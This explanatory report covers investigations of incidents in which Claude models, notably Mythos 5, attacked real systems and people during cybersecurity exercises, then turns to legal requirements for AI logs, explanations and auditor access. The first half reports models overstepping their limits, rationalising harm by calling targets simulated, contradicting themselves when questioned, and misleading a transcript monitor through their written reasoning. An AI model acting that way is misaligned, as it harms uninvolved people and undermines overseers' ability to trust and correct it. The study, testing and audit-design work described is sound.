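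By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had misread the evidence in a way that suited them, but it had not determined whether they had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real. In a full reassessment published on 9 September, it identified two faults in the models: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence selectively in favour of what they were already doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

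### Showing the model its own evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the run, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and taken no position on the other 27%.

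The model could therefore recognise the signs when it saw them alone. The comparison probably overstates the bias, though, because the copies had not seen the prompt stating that there was no internet access, and a careful person would have given that prompt some weight too. Mythos 5's handling of later evidence is harder to excuse. When automated systems on the internet reacted to its actions, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

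The research model had a milder version of the same problem. Copies of it judged 66% of the evidence real, while the model judged 31% real in its reasoning during the run. Anthropic also replayed the period when the model considered whether the internet was real. In 75% of the replays, the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

### Asking the model what it was doing

In *follow-up questioning*, investigators cut a transcript at some point, insert a question from a person and record how the model answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in nearly nine in ten answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model carried out the plan.

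Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that its reply was a private note, 27% of the time compared with 13% in ordinary answers. When it admitted some risk, often with a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them.

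As Anthropic reasoned, two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports of what the model believed, but the model may not have had a settled belief to report. Its answers may instead have depended on how it was questioned. Opus 4.7, for example, usually said that it had permission to attack its target. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had none. These concessions may show that the model had never thought about permission, or only that it could tell which answer the questions suggested.

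### Rerunning the incident with edits

*Resampling* means running a model again from a point in a logged episode, usually with something edited, to see whether its behaviour changes. It does not rely on the model's account of itself. Anthropic did it like this:

1. Researchers cut the transcript just before the action they wanted to explain.
2. They edited something the model had seen, for example by adding details to its last result that suggested a real system.
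3. They let the model continue from there many times. Where a run lasted several steps, another Claude model invented the results of its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. A language model graded each continuation, and the researchers compared the rate of harmful actions with the rate for the unedited transcript.

At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Adding evidence that the target was a real system increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added evidence.

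This result weakened the July explanation the most. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have gone ahead less often when it doubted that. But the doubt may have been slight, since a model can write that a target "might" be real and still treat a simulation as much more likely.

A stronger edit supports this more cautious reading. When researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have needed near certainty that a target was real before it would leave it alone. Because the action could harm strangers, it should have held back unless it was nearly certain that the target wasn't real.

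Resampling also showed that Opus 4.7 attacked for a different reason: it had not been told that it lacked permission. In unedited runs, it took some action against the real company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

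The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be lucky. When researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would still be attacking after 100 actions in about 57% of runs (0.945¹⁰). The figure would be higher if a model that carries on once tends to carry on every time. The log was accurate, but it recorded only one of the ways the run could have gone.

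### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that the models continued partly because they had already started. To test this, researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. When the message was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. When one step of the model's own work followed the message, it stopped in 55% of runs, and when three steps followed, it stopped in 40%. Without the message it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect.

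A separate incident produced stronger evidence of momentum. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to attack an uninvolved software developer.

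In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. Even with 16 additions indicating that the developer was a real person unconnected to the test, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

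In Anthropic's replays of the same incident, intervening worked much better before the attack began than after. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that warning the model of the harm beforehand cut the share of runs in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of runs, and in only 5% when researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. This may be why a single clear statement worked so well at action 67 of the earlier incident, when Mythos 5 had not yet committed to its plan.

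### What resampling requires

Resampling requires the saved text of the episode and the exact version of the model, but it doesn't require reading the model's activations. An outsider could do it by sending the model a long transcript, but outsiders often can't get access to the right version. The research model was internal and the Opus 4.6 involved was an early version, so only Anthropic could rerun them or let someone else do it.

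The method has other weaknesses. Invented results may not resemble what the model would have seen, and the model may notice. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replays of the incident because it mentioned simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. A transcript cut late in a run also contains the harmful steps the model has already taken, which may encourage it to carry on.

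### What interpretability added

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's activations for doubts that the model had not written down. It used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose but sometimes make things up, and a *template lens*, which measures how similar an activation is to the average activation that comes before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the descriptions suggested that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. In 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (4%), the descriptions repeatedly referred to rationalising, for example to "building a justification for continuing".

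This evidence all suggests that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed, but none of it is strong. As Anthropic points out, a model that writes an argument for continuing is building a justification for continuing, so the description may only restate the text. To interpret the 19%, one would also want to know how often the descriptions call a simulated environment real. Anthropic called the interpretability results inconclusive on their own. Without them, an investigator would reach much the same verdict on Mythos 5, because resampling had already shown that its stated doubts did not change what it did.

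Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since Anthropic's mistake in July came from reading written reasoning, and experience with a kind of evidence doesn't make it accurate. But researchers have to know what to edit before they can resample, and they got their ideas from the written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues list their reliance on it as a limitation, but say they could not have understood the incident at all without it.

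### Monitors that read the excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

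The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. When the monitor saw only the actions and results, it flagged nothing, so removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in this case. It is probably safest to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and accept the extra false alarms. That would have caught all three incidents.

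Monitors that act during a run did better. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and found that they reliably catch behaviour like this.

### What each method established

Six of the incidents' seven runs came from three well-studied cases, which is too few to measure how often such behaviour happens. So Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise and ran them 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that identifies these tests as simulations is correct, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

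| Method | What it supported | Main weakness | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching logs | There were four incidents, at known times and against known systems | Covers only the transcripts someone includes | Logs |
| Reading written reasoning | The models usually described their targets as simulated or as part of the exercise | The stated reason may not be what drove the action | Logs with the reasoning |
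| Showing results in isolation | Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system | Removes context that gave some reason to expect a simulation | Logs and the model |
| Follow-up questions | Mythos 5 contradicted itself about possible harm | Answers change with the wording | Logs and the exact model |
| Resampling | Doubt did not deter Mythos 5, but a clear statement early on did | Invented results and earlier harmful steps can affect behaviour | Logs and the exact model |
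| Interpretability | Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not write down | Small signals and false descriptions | Weights and activations |
| Simulated repeats | Mythos 5 acts this way more often than newer models | The environment really is a simulation | The model |

### Where the behaviour came from

None of these methods explains how Mythos 5 came to reason this way, which depends on its training. Anthropic searched the model's training records and found milder forms of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying the environment was simulated, which was true during training.

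The best lead came from two versions of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had trained before the release, one of them with tasks that reward the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle and stopping. Anthropic released the version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it much more usable. After the incidents, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

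Anthropic now thinks leaving those tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the incident. It needed its training records and a saved copy of a half-trained model to learn even this much, and neither is part of any log of the incident.

Even with full access to its own training records, Anthropic does not fully understand the root cause of the biased reasoning or why it seems particularly severe in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about training.

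### Waiting for METR

METR wants independent researchers to lead incident investigations or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the questions METR wants answered, including how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident, whether the agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and which parts of its training were responsible. METR says outside experts need to be able to run the models and analyse the training data to answer these questions.

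Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported in September that the initial term was eight weeks, with the option to extend it. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

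Until it does, the reassessment of these four cases remains Anthropic's judgment of its own models. The UK institute's work supports it, because Järviniemi and colleagues also found reasoning biased towards finishing the task, but they studied a different incident and discussed their findings with Anthropic as they went. METR could check the September conclusions more directly by resampling the same transcripts. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing giving METR the model access this would require.

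## Setting requirements for records, explanations and auditor access

METR can review Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic agreed to share its transcripts. A legislator or regulator can make such cooperation compulsory, but must specify what it requires. A rule can require an organisation to keep records, give reasons for its decisions or open its system to an auditor. An organisation can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a lender could log every refusal for ten years and still be unable to tell an applicant why it refused her.

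Much of the relevant law is European. The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists as including credit assessment. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The GDPR, the EU's older data protection law, also covers automated decisions about people. In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers credit refusals.

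| Rule | Demand | Operative words | Would a log alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Record | "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system" | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Record | Keep the logs for "at least six months" | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Reason, for the deployer | "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | No |
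| AI Act, Article 86 | Reason, for the person affected | "the main elements of the decision taken" | No |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Reason, for the person affected | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | No |
| Regulation B | Reason, for the applicant | "specific" and "principal reason(s)" | Only if it already contains accurate reasons |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Audit | Outside auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | No |

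### Keeping a record

Article 12 requires providers to build systems whose logs help people notice when a system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help them monitor it in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*). It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

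No such list applies to credit models, so the lender's entry for decision 48,213 goes well beyond the legal minimum. An entry with only the time, a reference number and the outcome might comply if the regulator accepted that these were the relevant events, but nobody could replay the decision from it. The Article is about monitoring a system, so a drafter who also wants people to be able to reconstruct individual decisions should write that purpose into the rule.

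Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must do so only "to the extent such logs are under their control". EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the provider's duties, has a similar condition. An applicant who is refused in March and first suspects discrimination in October may find that the log entry no longer exists. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may be kept longer.

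Article 26 also requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee the system. *IAPP's EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams plan to prove this with an organisational chart. It recommends naming the reviewer, defining when that person must step in, and recording what happened when the system went wrong. Officer 27's 40-second approval would be useful evidence here, but unfavourable to the lender.

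The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments.

A system already in use on the relevant date stays outside the rules until someone significantly changes its design, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private lender could start using version 4.2 in November 2027 and stay exempt by leaving its design unchanged. That may discourage lenders from improving outdated models. The agent that answers letters is probably outside the rules altogether,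 because it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness.

### Giving a reason

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13*. "Interpret" could mean knowing that 0.80 is a refusal probability and when not to trust it, or knowing why the model produced 0.80. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 72*, part of the Act's preamble, ties the duty to concerns about "opacity and complexity", which favours the second reading. But the Article requires the instructions to include information for explaining outputs only "where applicable". A provider could probably sell an opaque model with good instructions, but a log would not replace those instructions.

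Article 86 entitles the affected person to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). A log covers the system's role by showing that the model's output led to the refusal, but it does not show that debt and income mattered only in combination, which is surely a main element. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively. That is a sensible test, since an applicant can do little with the statement that the lender used AI.

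It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III but did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Before the amendments, the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) had told consumers that the Article 86 right would apply from the same date. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could answer that Annex III names credit assessment and that the EU chose not to postpone Article 86.

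The GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation if a decision about them was fully automated. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the customer asked the credit company how it had assessed them. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data.

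The Court held that a company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or a description of every step, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender has to run the model again to produce this counterfactual explanation, so the log of inputs and outputs is not enough.

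The words "actually applied" in effect also require explanations to be faithful, so a clear and plausible post-hoc explanation would still fall short if it misdescribed the model.

Since the 1970s, US law has required creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, a creditor cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the creditor actually considered, and advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote in a circular that a complex model does not excuse a creditor from giving reasons. Agencies can withdraw circulars, but the regulation has no exception for complex models.

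The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the main reasons. Suppose a simple scoring system gives an applicant 20 points for income and 15 for debt:

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 15 |
| Average for all applicants | 45 | 35 |
| Average for applicants who only just passed | 25 | 30 |

The applicant is 25 points short on income and 20 on debt when compared with all applicants, so income ranks as the first reason. Debt ranks first if the lender compares her only with those who just passed, because she is then 5 points short on income and 15 on debt. The commentary describes both comparisons as acceptable. With two factors the lender can list both, but with 25 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons she is given. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the lender to state its comparison and use the same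 one for everybody.

### Opening the system to an auditor

Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit model assesses its own compliance before launch, so the Act does not require an outside audit for most lenders. For some biometric systems and regulated products, an approved outside body does the assessment. Under Annex VII, that body can see the trained model's parameters only if it needs them to assess compliance and has exhausted other reasonable means. National authorities must meet a similar condition before they can read source code.

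The 2026 amendments gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It can order companies to preserve data, give access to their systems and explain them. It can also inspect their premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Banks' own systems mostly remain under financial supervisors.

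The newest US commitment is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under the accord they signed at the White House in September. A signed contract with an auditor might satisfy this commitment, but a log would not. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will check.

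In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking regulators replaced guidance, in place since 2011, on how US banks should manage the risks of their models. The new guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and agents because they are changing so fast. It would cover the lender's credit model but not the agent that answers letters. Keeping a log would not be enough to follow it, because it calls for banks to validate their models and monitor how they perform.

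### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only query a model learn too little. Such auditors cannot try every input, so their results depend on which inputs they choose. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which change to an input pushes the model hardest towards a failure, instead of guessing. She can also *fine-tune* a copy of the model (train it a little further) to see whether dangerous abilities come back. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety training. They also call for outside-the-box access, which includes documentation, code, training data and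 the results of the company's own tests.

In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. They argue that if no classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish the two groups, this would be stronger evidence of even-handedness than any number of sample conversations. That is true, but the example is weaker than it looks because a capable language model almost certainly represents a user's politics once it has read them. As with the neighbourhood in the applicant's letter, representing them doesn't show that the model uses them.

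Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture, and the trained model. They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will face. With queries, an auditor can also run one standard test on many systems and try situations that have not happened yet, without seeing much that the company wants to protect.

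Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show what the developers intended or why they made their choices. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Anyone who had seen the weighting could have questioned it at the start.

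The two papers address different kinds of audit. A city that wants to know whether a hiring tool selects men more often than women can find out with queries, and access to the weights would add little. An auditor checking whether a language model has a hidden dangerous ability is searching for rare failures in an enormous space of inputs, and in that case Casper and colleagues have the better argument.

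Evidence since 2024 supports parts of both. Access to weights added almost nothing in tests on small clinical models, and the best tools in AuditBench did not need it. Investigators of the Mythos 5 incidents most needed the exact model version and the saved transcripts. The best lead on the source of the behaviour was in Anthropic's training records, so an auditor with the weights but no documents would have missed it. A rule that can secure only a few kinds of access should probably start with queries to the version in use, the logs and the internal documents. The case for access to weights may get stronger as models write out less of their reasoning.

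The EU's condition that other means must have failed works well when an auditor has a specific claim to check, such as a gap in refusal rates. It works poorly when she is searching for hidden failures, because she would have to show that she needs the weights before she knows what she is looking for. It might be better to base access on how severe a missed failure would be.

### Access without handing over the weights

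Companies have good reasons to protect their weights. A competitor that obtained the lender's model would gain a trade secret, which would mostly harm the lender. Someone who stole the weights of the most capable language models could fine-tune away the safeguards, which would put everyone at risk. The security objection is therefore strongest for the models that auditors are least able to assess through queries, and the rules need some way for auditors to examine weights without being able to take them away.

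Casper and colleagues describe several:

- *Remote tools.* The auditor sends analysis code through an interface, and the company's servers run it on the real model and return the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, provided she can run any analysis she likes without copying the parameters.
- *Mock models.* The company gives her a stand-in for the model and its data. She develops her tests on the stand-in and submits the finished tests for the company to run on the real ones.
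- *Secure rooms.* She works at the company's premises with full access, and nothing leaves the building without a check.

Remote auditing tools can reveal more about a model than they appear to. Suppose the interface lets an auditor read a neuron's activation, 0.5, and the product of that activation and the weight of its next connection, −0.25. Dividing the product by the activation gives the weight, −0.5, and enough such queries could recover a large part of the model. Sharing a few weights directly may be safer than allowing those queries. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company should be able to object to a specific request and have a third party decide the dispute.

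With remote tools and mock models, the auditor also has to trust that the company ran her code on the right model. The company could publish a hash of the model file in advance, but she would still need some proof that her results came from that file. A secure room avoids most of this problem but requires travel and staff on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

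Confidentiality duties can reduce the remaining risk, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another, so a company's own employees may be more likely than its auditors to carry secrets to a competitor. This is a good reply to the claim that outside access is uniquely dangerous, but it is less reassuring about theft by a government, which could try to bribe or hack each additional person with access.

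Trade secrets are easier to handle. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The Court also ruled that national law cannot generally exclude access in such cases, as Austrian law had. The same arrangement could work for auditors.

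Audits that only query a model cost less than white-box audits, because auditors can reuse a standard test when the model changes. White-box work needs rarer skills, and auditors must adapt it to each model. But documents from the developer can save them a great deal of time. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and an auditor who receives the developer's code does not have to repeat that work.

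### When the supplier holds the evidence

So far the lender has mostly owned its model. Suppose that it buys its scores from another firm instead, and rents the language model behind its agent. The applicant complains to the lender, but the evidence is divided:

| The lender holds | The supplier holds |
|---|---|
| The application form and the figures it sent | The weights and the exact version that ran |
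| The score it received | Training data and test results |
| The threshold and who approved it | Known faults and complaints from other customers |
| The letter to the applicant | Any written reasoning it did not pass on |

Under Article 86, the lender must give the explanation, but the provider has most of the information needed for a good one. Article 26 does not solve this, because it requires the lender to keep only the logs under its own control. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the provider to supply instructions, including, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

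If the lender builds a credit system on someone else's general-purpose AI system, it can become the provider of a new high-risk system and take on all the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments then require the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and offer targeted technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these obligations if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is a large exception, because one line in the terms of service might be enough.

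Under a separate provision, the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies it with models or components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendments made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The written agreement protects the provider, and a lender that merely uses a finished product has to negotiate its own. Its contract should at least cover:

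- the exact version behind each output, and notice before it changes
- how long the supplier keeps old versions and will rerun them on request
- permission to query the model with altered inputs, so that the lender can test an explanation
- access for the lender's auditors and regulators on the same terms as for the supplier's own

A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get any of this from a large AI company. A rule that puts every duty on the lender would then require something it cannot provide, and the lender's only lawful choice may be a different supplier or a simpler model.

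The law can also put the duty on whoever holds the evidence. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a firm that produces a score is itself making an automated decision if others rely heavily on the score. The customer in the Austrian case could therefore demand an explanation from the credit company, not only from the phone company that refused the contract. Under Regulation B, by contrast, the creditor must give the reasons even when it buys the score. US credit bureaus usually supply a few standard reasons with each score, which the lender can pass on, but the lender cannot check whether they are accurate unless it can query the model.

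### What makes an audit more than paperwork

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, is an early example of a law that requires AI audits. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The law requires little else, and it does not forbid employers from using a tool that does badly in the audit.

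The employer hires the auditor, who might hesitate to upset a client. Cen and Alur call such auditors "external" and reserve "third-party" for auditors the company does not hire, such as regulators or journalists. The White House accord also relies on auditors hired by the companies. Financial auditing has the same weakness, so US law has a public board oversee the auditors and restricts their conflicts of interest. The EU's Digital Services Act stops a firm from auditing the same large platform for more than ten years in a row. An AI rule could go further and have the regulator choose the auditor while the company pays.

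A narrow scope can weaken an audit just as easily. The New York audits normally use records of the tool's past decisions, and employers can leave some of them out, such as those from a particular period, if they disclose it. The audits also exclude candidates who never stated their race or sex, because the rules forbid guessing. Auditors should therefore report which version of the tool they tested, whose data they used and what access they had. Casper and colleagues say that interpreting any audit requires knowing the auditor's access, since finding no problems means much less after a day of queries than after a month with the weights and internal documents.

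The rules also require the New York audits to be "statistically significant" without specifying what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur show that this presumption determines who benefits from missing evidence. Suppose a law allows a gap of five percentage points between two groups' approval rates. A lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, but provides only 100 records for each group. The standard error of the gap is about 7 points.

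If the auditor presumes that the lender complies, she can find a violation only when the gap exceeds the limit by about 1.64 standard errors, or 11.5 points. The gap exceeds the limit by 10 points, so the lender passes. With 5,000 records for each group, the required margin would shrink to about 1.6 points, and the lender would clearly fail with the same gap. The presumption therefore gives the lender an incentive to hand over as few records as possible.

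If the law instead presumes that a lender breaks the rule until it proves otherwise, a lender with 100 records for each group would fail even if it approved exactly 50% of both. Its gap of zero is only five points below the limit, and the margin of error is more than 11 points. With 5,000 records for each group it would pass, so it has a strong reason to hand over more. Reversing the presumption burdens honest companies, especially small ones with few records, so it fits best where the company controls the evidence and a mistake would do serious harm.

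Finally, someone must have the power to act on an audit's findings. The 2011 US banking guidance called for "effective challenge" of a bank's models, which depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. An auditor may have the right incentives and enough competence but still achieve nothing if the company can ignore her report. The AI Office can fine a company and order it to correct a system, and can use its powers to demand access and preserve data to check whether the company has done so.

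Most lenders will answer to national authorities instead. EU countries had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. According to a Future of Privacy Forum timeline written in the summer of 2026, only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact.
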